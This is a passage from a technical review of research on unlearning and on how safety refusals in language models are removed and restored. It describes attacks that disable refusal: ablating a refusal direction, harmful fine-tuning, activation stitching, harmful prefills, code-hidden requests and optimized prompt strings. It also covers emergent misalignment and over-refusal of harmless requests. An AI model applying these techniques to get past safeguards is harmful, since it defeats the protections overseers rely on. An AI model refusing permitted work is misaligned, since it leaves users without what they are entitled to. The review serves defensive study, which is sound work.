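| Unlearned model | J-Access | Depth of removal | Test facts revived |
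|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts came back. If readability controlled recovery, fewer would have returned. However, the drop in J-Access was modest, and the penalty also reduced the models' general ability, so other changes may have contributed to the increase. The shallow GradDiff models also had slightly lower J-Access than the models without a penalty, but almost three times as many facts returned.

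### How far the hidden states moved

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning changed the hidden states overall, rather than looking for particular facts. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the original accuracy, and catastrophic if the model also loses knowledge it was supposed to keep.

They used four main measures:

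- *PCA similarity* is the cosine between the directions along which hidden states vary most before and after unlearning.
- *PCA shift* tracks how far the average hidden state has moved along the original model's two main directions.
- *Centered kernel alignment* compares which inputs have similar hidden states in the two models. It is 1 if the pattern is the same and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.
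- *Fisher information* is the average squared gradient for each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

To summarize the shift in one number, they averaged its size over the *L* layers:

distance = (1/*L*) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the movements of a layer's average hidden state along the two directions. If it moves by 3 along one and 4 along the other, the layer contributes a distance of 5.

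None of these measures shows how well a linear probe can read the knowledge. If unlearning moved every hidden state by the same vector, the distance could be large, yet a probe trained on the shifted states would work exactly as well as the old probe did on the original ones.

The table shows accuracy on the removed material for two models. Gradient ascent raises the loss on this material, and negative preference optimization (NPO) raises it more gently. The relearning data was the removed material.

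| Model and method | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, mild | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, moderate | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent, aggressive | 133.2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, moderate | 2.6 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent, aggressive | 33.9 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
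| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO, aggressive | 1.3 | 20.6% | 43.6% |

For gradient ascent, the distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting much better than accuracy after unlearning does. All three Yi models had low accuracy after unlearning, but only the one with a large distance failed to recover. However, the scale differs between models and methods, so no single distance threshold identifies irreversible forgetting. The aggressive NPO model had moved only half as far as the moderate gradient-ascent model, yet it recovered much less.

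The irreversible gradient-ascent cases are also not successful removals. Even after relearning, the aggressive version of Yi-6B scored only 1.8% on the material it was supposed to keep. Its hidden states for that material had moved nearly as far as those for the removed material, so the large distance shows that the model is broken. Xu and colleagues found a few cases where lasting forgetting was more selective, but they tried to reverse those only with data other than the removed material.

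*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the opposite relationship. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those that had changed more internally on the removed topic tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Some versions had barely changed, so they had little lost accuracy to regain, while others had changed selectively and regained a lot. Versions that had changed greatly on all topics had collapsed and recovered little. The correlation between overall change and recovery can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which failures are in the sample.

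Xu and colleagues also varied the amount and source of the relearning data for one version of Yi-6B. Relearning on 10% of the removed material raised accuracy from 0% to 67%, while the same amount of retained or unrelated data had almost no effect. When the amount equaled all of the removed material, retained data raised accuracy to 76% and unrelated data to 66%. Every run started from the same hidden states, so those states cannot explain the differences. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise reports that recovery depends more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic.

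The results with unrelated data are also better evidence of recovery than those with the removed material, because unrelated data cannot teach the removed facts.

### Models that never saw the material

For comparison, filtering a topic out of the pretraining data leaves a model largely without that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents likely to contain hazardous biological knowledge, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on harmless questions as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge.

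The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text. This is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand, but only about 0.06% of the original training data. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, the most robust of the existing safeguards. Circuit-breaking is meant to erase all linearly encoded information about the topic from the hidden states. If it does so even partly, this is another case in which knowledge returns quickly even though a probe can't read it well.

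In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and then measured both readability and relearning. The filtered models lacked the medical facts but could still understand and use them when a passage in the prompt supplied them. Rathi and Radford show that this distinction matters for what a probe should test.

Medical knowledge returned slowly to the filtered models, although a linear probe on them distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one on an unfiltered model. The gap between the probes narrowed as the models grew. Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model, which had never seen the medical tokens, needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and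 then unlearned it with RMU. This was despite the RMU model starting out much worse at predicting medical text.

Knowledge of a topic therefore may not return quickly even when a probe can read the topic. Defenders of the geometric view can reply that "this is about medicine" is the wrong concept to probe, because answering a medical question requires distinguishing things within medicine. Probes on the filtered models did worse than probes on the unfiltered model at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. For this finer distinction, low readability and slow learning occur together, as the geometric view predicts. But data filtering causes both, so their occurring together doesn't show that one depends on the other.

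The topic information that a probe could read did seem useful for a different behavior. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models that had never seen medical tokens learned to refuse these questions without refusing others. Refusing requires only recognizing the topic. So the same model can learn one behavior about medicine quickly and another slowly.

### How far the weights moved

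A rival explanation, which doesn't involve hidden states, is that unlearning may change the weights so little that a short run of fine-tuning moves them back. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. Fine-tuning on only the other training images raised accuracy on the unlearned ones from around 50% to nearly 100%. Siddiqui and colleagues could predict resistance to relearning from the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and from whether the loss stays low along a straight path between them.

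*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines models at points along a path from the original weights to the unlearned weights. The models first stopped reproducing the wording of the removed text and showed deeper forgetting only further along the path. This helps explain why light unlearning leaves so much knowledge behind.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that in language models, how far unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor of how much removed text returns. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.36, or −0.10 without the models made by the paper's own unlearning method. On a small Llama model, RMU moved the weights further than GradDiff did, yet about twice as much of the text returned after RMU.

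Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix, the gradient for the weight *W*ᵢⱼ is proportional to the input *x*ⱼ. If an input is active only for the removed topic, training on anything else leaves the weights attached to it almost untouched, so a change made there should last. They score each weight by

*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · (size of *x*ⱼ on removed data) / (size of *x*ⱼ on retained data)

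and define *R*ᵢⱼ in the same way with the fraction inverted. If *D* contains the squared changes to the weights, the predictor is

cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*)

The predictor is high when unlearning has changed the weights that matter for the removed topic and left the others unchanged. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the models made by the paper's own method. The correlation persisted even when the relearning data included the removed facts, where the argument about inactive inputs is weaker. But the predictor mostly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust nearly all of them, and it ranks the methods in the second group only roughly.

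*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearning methods that start from about the same accuracy. A method that changes only the parts of the model responsible for the topic slowed recovery, but accuracy still rose substantially with more training.

Two further results support an explanation based on weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracks networks that represent logical clauses. When fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored an erased one, the weights moved almost exactly back along the path of the erasure. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate the outputs of a model never trained on that material. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. When they instead trained a randomly initialized network to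 imitate an unlearned model, the unwanted capability did not carry over. Training a model to match such outputs is evidently not enough to remove knowledge already in its weights.

The weight-based explanation could also account for part of the J-Access result. Light unlearning leaves both the weights and the hidden states nearly unchanged, so a model would score high on J-Access and recover quickly even if readability itself had no effect. Song and colleagues controlled for general ability and apparent forgetting, but not for which weights had moved or how far. Chen and colleagues did not compare their predictor with a probe. Their predictor also uses the model's internal activity, through the inputs *x*ⱼ, so even the better weight-based forecast depends partly on how the model represents the topic.

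## Is refusal quick to remove and restore because it occupies few directions?

Training on ten harmful examples can undo most of a model's refusals, and training on similarly few safe examples can restore them. One explanation is that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's hidden states, or on a few directions in its weights, so training has little to change and may need only a few examples.

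The hidden-state version and the weight version of this idea need separate evidence.

### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that switches refusal on and off in each chat model they tested. They computed it as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, the method that Marks and Tegmark used for truth. Next they removed this direction from the hidden states at every layer and token:

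*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

Here *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. If *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 5), then *r* · *h* is 7 and *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r*. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that removing the refusal direction raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 92.5% for Llama 3 8B, from 0.2% to 90.4% for Llama 2 7B and from 4.2% to 78.9% for Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples has about as large an effect.

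These experiments change the hidden states directly, without training, so they don't show that gradient descent would find the same shortcut after ten examples. If all six models that Lee and colleagues tested have a refusal direction, its existence also can't explain why refusal collapsed after a different number of examples in each model.

Refusal may occupy several directions even if one is enough to control it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can control refusal. A cone contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions, so the difference between two averages may be only one of many directions that would work.

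*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals made because a request is unsafe, unclear, or beyond the model's abilities. Each type had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the types share, and suggests that other features shape the style of each refusal. So although the types have distinct directions, their effect on behavior is closer to that of a single direction. Other research has traced refusal to a small share of a model's components.

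### Recognizing harm and refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both. *Minionese* describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues separated the two. They extracted a harmfulness direction from a token in the instruction and a refusal direction from a token after the instruction, and showed by intervention that the two directions work separately. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

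Two other papers support the separation between harm recognition and refusal. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even extreme strengthening of the harm-recognition direction did not increase refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines one multilingual model, in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most in the middle layers, but the change that produces a refusal grows through the late layers. The cosine between the harm direction and that change never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value, so the two were nearly orthogonal.

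Refusal also depends on different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports on four models. Refusal depended on harm in two of them, though only one of these results comes from an intervention. It depended on broader moral content in a third, and the evidence on the fourth was unclear.

Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions suggest that models learn to recognize harmful prompts before they learn to refuse them. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, using three methods. Each method shifted the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the resulting directions differed between methods. In nearly every case, however, hidden states at the first layer already had some causal effect on refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to harm concepts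 learned in pretraining. This agrees with the high probe scores that Lee and colleagues found in base models.

A probe for harmful requests measures whether the model's representations distinguish them from harmless ones, and this distinction mostly survives when fine-tuning removes refusals. It can help explain how a model learns from few examples which requests to refuse, but it is a poor guide to how many examples would make the model stop refusing.

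### One safe example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then for ten passes on one safe example. The safe example paired a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. GPT-4.1 received ten safe examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After restoration |
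|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten safe examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

More harmful data did not make restoration harder. After 1,000 harmful examples, one safe example still took Llama from 99.4% to 0%. The safe example also worked when the harmful training set included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

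The single example came from a search over 256 candidates. The search favored an example that would bring the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's, while keeping its answers on ordinary tasks close to the fine-tuned model's. The method therefore uses more information than one example contains. But the choice of example made only a modest difference. On a Llama 2 chat model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, single examples about specific kinds of harm, such as fraud or malware, reduced the rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%. Each of three broader refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less.

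As with the locked models, the improvement goes far beyond what one example could teach, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to refuse. Restoring refusal would then be a case of elicitation, however many directions refusal occupies.

#### Was the model refusing too much?

A model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the restored models' scores barely changed on writing database queries, solving math problems and summarizing dialogues. They did not use a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

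Such a benchmark can reveal problems that an attack success rate does not measure. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B ordinary refusal training, which reduced its attack success rate on plain harmful requests to 0.2%, but the model then wrongly refused 39.5% of harmless test prompts.

The one-example results may carry a similar risk. The restored Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all ended below their original attack success rates. In a further test, the safe example trained the model to answer "Tell me something bad" with "I don't understand what you're asking for." This evasive reply doesn't mention harm or rules, but training on it reduced the attack success rate of both Llama models to zero. Some of the apparent recovery could be a general reluctance to answer anything that sounds suspicious.

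### The shape of the safety gradient

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the geometry of gradients. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition breaks it down into simple pieces:

*G* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, *v*ᵢ, and changes the layer's output along one direction, *u*ᵢ. Its size is the singular value *σ*ᵢ. The share of the gradient in the *k* largest pieces is the sum of their squared singular values divided by the same sum over all pieces. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the largest piece alone accounts for 100/110, or 91%.

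For safe examples, the 20 largest components accounted for 86% of the gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen. The weight matrices have thousands of possible directions, so these gradients are strongly low-rank.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradient from one safe example with the average gradient over the whole set of safe examples. If the columns of *U* and *Ū* are the output directions of the two gradients, the overlap is

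*φ* = ‖*U*ᵀ*Ū*‖² / (the smaller number of directions)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the space spanned by the other, and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.005. For three general refusals, the overlaps ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the four models. One example therefore changes the weights in much the same way as the full set, which would explain why the full set is unnecessary.

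To test this explanation, the researchers applied only the *k* largest pieces of the safety gradient to the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model, without further training. The paper gives two figures for how many pieces were enough for recovery, 20 in one place and 50 in another. The size of the change also mattered. When it was below 0.8 times a standard step, many attacks still succeeded, and when it was above 1.2 times, the model began to refuse harmless requests and did worse on its task. The paper doesn't report over-refusal anywhere else.

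#### Is a low-rank gradient special to safety?

The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token:

*G* = Σₜ *δ*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ

Here *x*ₜ is the layer's input at token *t*, and *δ*ₜ describes how the loss responds to the layer's output there. Each term has a rank of 1, so an example with 40 tokens cannot produce a gradient of rank higher than 40. A 40-token recipe for soup has a low-rank gradient as well. (In Llama 2, the measured share still rises from 95% at 100 pieces to 99% at 1,000, so those gradients must cover more than one short example or include numerical noise.)

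Low gradient rank could explain why refusal returns so quickly only if behaviors that take thousands of examples had higher-rank gradients. Zhang and colleagues do not publish that comparison. The high overlap between examples is more informative because the token limit does not guarantee it. This overlap also resembles the gradient agreement that Je and Raffel used to predict how much data a task needed.

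The formula also relates the two geometries. The inputs *x*ₜ come from the model's hidden states, while the terms *δ*ₜ depend on the target text and the layers above. The overlap measure uses the output directions, which come from the *δ*ₜ terms. Two refusals could therefore overlap heavily because they use similar words, even if the hidden states for their prompts had little in common.

Zhang and colleagues add a proof that the number of gradient steps need not grow with the size of the model. Up to a constant, the number needed to bring the loss within *ε* of its minimum is at most

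*r* · (*ℓ*/*μ*) · log(starting excess loss / *ε*)

The effective rank *r* is the total curvature of the loss over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one direction, so curvatures of 10, 5 and 5 give an effective rank of 2. The constant *ℓ* is an upper limit on the largest curvature, and *μ* is a lower limit on how steep the loss is at a given height above its minimum. In line with the theorem, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

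But the proof assumes that the curvature has a low effective rank, which the gradient measurements support only indirectly. It also covers only the loss on the training example, so it doesn't explain why a model would refuse other harmful requests, which is what an account of example counts most needs to explain.

### From a direction to a weight change

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used a hidden-state direction to write a low-rank weight change by hand. They computed a safety direction *s* from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then edited every matrix *W* whose output the model adds to its hidden states:

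*W*′ = *W* + *α* *s* *w*ᵀ

Here *w* is the average of the rows of *W*, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. For an input *x*, the edit adds *α*(*w* · *x*)*s* to the output, which shifts it along the safety direction *s*. The change to each matrix has rank 1 and requires no gradient training. The edit raised the share of harmful requests refused from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat and from 89.8% to 99.6% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

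The same method was less reliable on the Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. Abu Shairah and colleagues could usually obtain a useful direction only by prompting the model to reject harmful requests. They removed the prompt before testing.

| Dolphin model | Refusals before | Direction found with safety prompt | Direction found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
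| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

In three of the four models, the edit reduced refusals when the direction came from ordinary prompts. In the 3B model, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily, but adding the safety prompt moved them apart.

So a hidden-state direction can be enough to restore refusal, provided the model still computes a suitable one. Restoring refusal this way supports the geometric view more directly than removing a direction does, because it changes the weights. However, the 50 pairs were used to locate a direction, so they don't count as fine-tuning examples. With the prompted direction, the edited models still answered 99.4% to 100% of ordinary instructions, but these instructions were not chosen to resemble harmful ones.

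### Restoring models with emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that narrow fine-tuning can cause, is also quick to reverse. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reversing it with "small amounts of benign data", even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Such data cannot teach a model to behave well in general, so most of the original behavior must have remained available.

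The paper also compares the models' hidden states before and after the harmful fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. A "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made models misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports features with similar effects in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models' rates of such answers back to near their original levels. As with refusal, a small change to the hidden states could control a broad behavior that a small amount of data had changed.

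That parallel doesn't show that training works through the same feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to prevent misalignment by penalizing such features or directions during training. One penalty stopped working by the second pass over the data. The other failed because the model learned to represent the trait along different directions. The paper's own method, which removes a subspace completely instead of penalizing it, still worked after a second pass.

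If training can move a behavior to other directions, the number of directions it occupies at the start does not determine how much training is needed to change it. The same paper also cites evidence that different narrow tasks produce overlapping low-rank weight updates. Representation geometry and weight geometry could therefore both contribute to emergent misalignment.

### Supplying a model with its earlier hidden states

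The activation stitching in *Representational Inertia* also tests how much safety training changes besides the refusal direction. It replaced a safety-trained model's hidden states at one layer with those of its base model.

Refusal fell almost to zero in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and by about half in three other models. The effect depended on the depth of the swap. Refusal was halfway to the base model's level when the swap was about 31% of the way through the layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and 88% in Tülu 3. Random noise of the same size as the swap left refusal intact. So did adding the average difference between the two models to every token, so a single fixed vector cannot reproduce the effect.

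A further experiment separated the difference between the base and safety-trained hidden states into the part along the refusal direction and the remainder. The table shows refusal rates after each kind of change.

| Model and layer | No change | Full swap | Only the part along the refusal direction | Everything except that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 10 | 97% | 30% | 97% | 47% |
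| Llama 2 7B, layer 20 | 97% | 1% | 50% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 24 | 93% | 57% | 80% | 91% |

In Llama 2, swapping the rest of the hidden state had a larger effect than swapping the refusal direction, especially at layer 10. In Qwen, swapping the refusal direction had the larger effect, but swapping either part alone had much less effect than swapping the whole hidden state.

The difference between the models also has a substantial component along the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the average difference and the refusal direction was −0.46 halfway through the layers and −0.53 three-quarters of the way through. Squaring these cosines shows that 21% and 28% of the average difference lies along the refusal direction. That is a lot for one direction among 4,096, but most of the difference lies in other directions.

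These results weaken the claim that refusal is easy to change because safety training altered only one hidden-state direction. One direction may be enough to switch refusal off even if many others also support it. But stitching supplies the base model's entire computation up to a layer, which is a much larger intervention than a few steps of fine-tuning. It also uses no training examples, so it does not show how many are needed to remove or restore refusal.

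#### Does a low-rank update make refusal easier to reverse?

A controlled part of the study instead varied the weight updates, training base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse with 1,000 to 20,000 examples and either full or low-rank fine-tuning. Every model refused at least 99% of harmful test requests. With low-rank updates, stitching at layers 12 to 20 of 32 halved the refusals gained in training in Llama. After full fine-tuning, stitching had this effect either at no layer or only at layers 30 and 31, where the output was mostly degenerate text.

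Low-rank safety training appears to leave refusal easier to reverse by stitching, although a rank-64 update was not consistently harder to reverse than a rank-8 one. In Qwen, the difference between full and low-rank training was much smaller. The number of safety examples had no consistent effect.

Training on one example can restore refusal, and the evidence favors gradient geometry as the explanation. A low-rank change to the weights was enough to restore refusal, and one refusal example produced nearly the same gradient directions as a whole set. Hidden-state geometry probably helps the restored refusals apply to the right requests. None of the experiments varied either kind of geometry and measured how many examples were needed, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

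### Training that spreads refusal out

If refusal is quick to remove because it is concentrated, spreading it out should raise the number of harmful examples needed. Xie and colleagues developed a training method, DeepRefusal, that stops a model from relying on one direction. During training, it removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and the model has to refuse anyway:

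*h*′ = *h* − *Q* *M* (*r* · *h*) *r*

*Q* is a random switch for each layer, and *M* is a random switch for each token at that layer. Each is on with probability 0.5, and the removal applies only where both are on, so it affects about a quarter of layer-token combinations. The training data also include harmful requests followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal.

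The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training used the same dataset.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Starting the answer with harmful text | 86.8% | 82.7% | 0.4% |
| Hiding the request in code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Adding an optimized string to the prompt | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% |

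The attack in the first row used a refusal direction computed separately for each model after training. After DeepRefusal, removing that direction no longer disabled refusal, so the model apparently had other ways to refuse. DeepRefusal was less effective in other tests, where the same attack succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 and hiding requests in code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

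Removing the direction more often during training also increased over-refusal. The trained Llama 3 model wrongly refused 20.0% of harmless test prompts when training never removed the direction, 28.5% when training removed it with probability 0.5, and 49.5% when training always removed it.

Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their paper's scope. They show that spreading refusal out can protect against prompts and steering, but not how many harmful examples would undo it.

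Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on answers with written safety reasoning, and preference training, in which the model learns to favor a good answer over a bad one. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, but rose gradually through the network after fine-tuning with safety reasoning.

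Spreading the causes of refusal more evenly over a model's components did not guarantee safety. In Gemma 2 9B, ordinary fine-tuning and preference training both spread them fairly evenly over the components that Nguyen and colleagues examined, but jailbreak prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.4% after preference training. Both models refused about a third of harmless test prompts. The Gemma model trained with reasoning refused only 0.8% of them, but jailbreaks succeeded against it 38.6% of the time.

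This comparison, too, tests jailbreak prompts and steering. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method could at once spread refusal out, separate safety cleanly from general ability, and let small edits correct refusal.

*Representational Inertia* describes another way to make refusal less dependent on one stage of the computation, which is to train a model to recover and refuse after the base model's hidden states replace its own for the prompt and the first ten tokens of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal under this attack rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, and refusal of jailbreak prompts rose from 51.0% to 74.6%. Refusal was only 65.1% when the replacement continued for the whole answer. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 87.6% to 77.1%. These attacks, too, leave the model's weights unchanged.

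The protection could plausibly extend to harmful fine-tuning. If several directions can each produce a refusal, training has to weaken all of them or overpower them together, which could take more steps and perhaps more examples.

But fine-tuning may cancel this advantage. Steering that removes one direction leaves the other routes to refusal untouched, whereas a gradient update simultaneously changes every trainable component that affects the loss. Training can also leave the refusal signal in place and strengthen compliance, as it did in the models that Guo and colleagues examined.

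The nearest available evidence concerns training that spreads refusals over more tokens of the answer, not over more directions. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, this training only partially protected against 100 harmful examples.

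## Can a measurement before fine-tuning forecast the loss of safety?

A developer can measure how easily a model loses its refusals by fine-tuning a copy on harmful examples. A forecast would make that training run unnecessary, and it would help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on data nobody has tried before. Some researchers base their forecasts on the model before fine-tuning, and others on the training data.

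### Equal refusals, different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models that behaved alike but had different training histories. They made two copies each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy received only safety training, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The other trained on harmful answers to the same requests before receiving the same safety training. Afterward, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful test requests.

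Yang and colleagues then examined the hidden states of both copies with the kind of readout that J-Access uses, which estimates which words a hidden state would lead to. They gave the copies 800 harmful requests, 100 for each of eight kinds of harm. At four points in each answer, they listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens at every layer between 45% and 90% of the way through the network.

Another language model judged each token without access to which copy, layer or answer it came from. It first rated whether the token named something concrete and relevant to the request, and then assigned it a role. In a request about unauthorized access, for example, "credentials" is a means of doing harm. The measure is the average number of tokens per list of 20 that name a harmful goal or a means to it. Words that only recognize a danger or help prevent it do not count. In a check of the relevance ratings,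 a human annotator agreed with the judge on 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

Finally, both copies went through the same harmful fine-tuning, a single pass over up to 1,000 examples. The table shows how many percentage points more the attack success rate rose in the copy with earlier harmful training than in the other copy. The first row gives the difference in harmful tokens per list before this fine-tuning, averaged over the eight kinds of harm. All figures are means of three training runs.

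| | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful tokens per list | 0.072 | 0.106 | 0.066 |
| Extra rise after 200 examples | 6.7 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| Extra rise after 400 examples | 4.4 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Extra rise after 600 examples | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Extra rise after 800 examples | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Extra rise after 1,000 examples | 2.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

The differences in hidden states are small. Even in the 4B model, the copy with earlier harmful training had only about one more harmful token in every nine lists. But at all three sizes, the copy with more harmful tokens lost more safety after 200 examples. The 7B result is the least certain because its gap of 4.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was over 7 points for each copy.

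The three model sizes also rank in the same order on both measures, with 4B first and 7B last. But three items would match by chance one time in six, and the order no longer holds at 800 examples, when the 4B gap has disappeared.

These results give partial information about how many examples each copy needed. The 4B copy with earlier harmful training needed at most 200 examples to reach a 40% attack success rate, since it was at 44.8% by then. The other copy was at 37.2% after 600 examples and 43.6% after 800, so it needed at least three times as many. Both copies had passed 30% by the first measurement, so the ratio at that threshold is unknown.

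#### How much depends on the readout

Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement without the matrix that relates each hidden state to the final layer, using one training run per model size. The difference between copies fell from 0.111 to −0.006 in the 0.5B model, from 0.121 to 0.052 in the 4B model and from 0.100 to 0.035 in the 7B model. The simpler measurement therefore showed almost no difference between the two copies of the 0.5B model, although they later differed by 6.7 points.

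They also used the original model's matrix for both copies, to check whether the difference came from fitting a separate matrix to each. The differences grew to 0.136, 0.302 and 0.242. This makes the basic finding more credible, but the 7B model now ranks ahead of the 0.5B model.

The difference could also come from how the answers are worded. Three of the four measurement points lie partway through each copy's own answer, so two differently worded refusals could produce different hidden states. Yang and colleagues did not measure both copies on the same answer.

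The paper's individual cases are striking but weak evidence. In one, "credentials" was among the 20 tokens while the 4B model was refusing a request, and the word appeared in the model's harmful answer after fine-tuning on 200 examples. But the word was in only one of the 72 lists for that request, and the researchers chose the cases after seeing the later answers.

#### History as a common cause

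Earlier harmful training may have caused both differences without the hidden states affecting susceptibility. The two rounds of harmful training seem to use the same 1,000 examples, so one copy was relearning answers that were new to the other. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn a reversed behavior faster the longer they were first trained on it. That alone could explain the extra rise, and using new examples in the second round would have avoided this problem.

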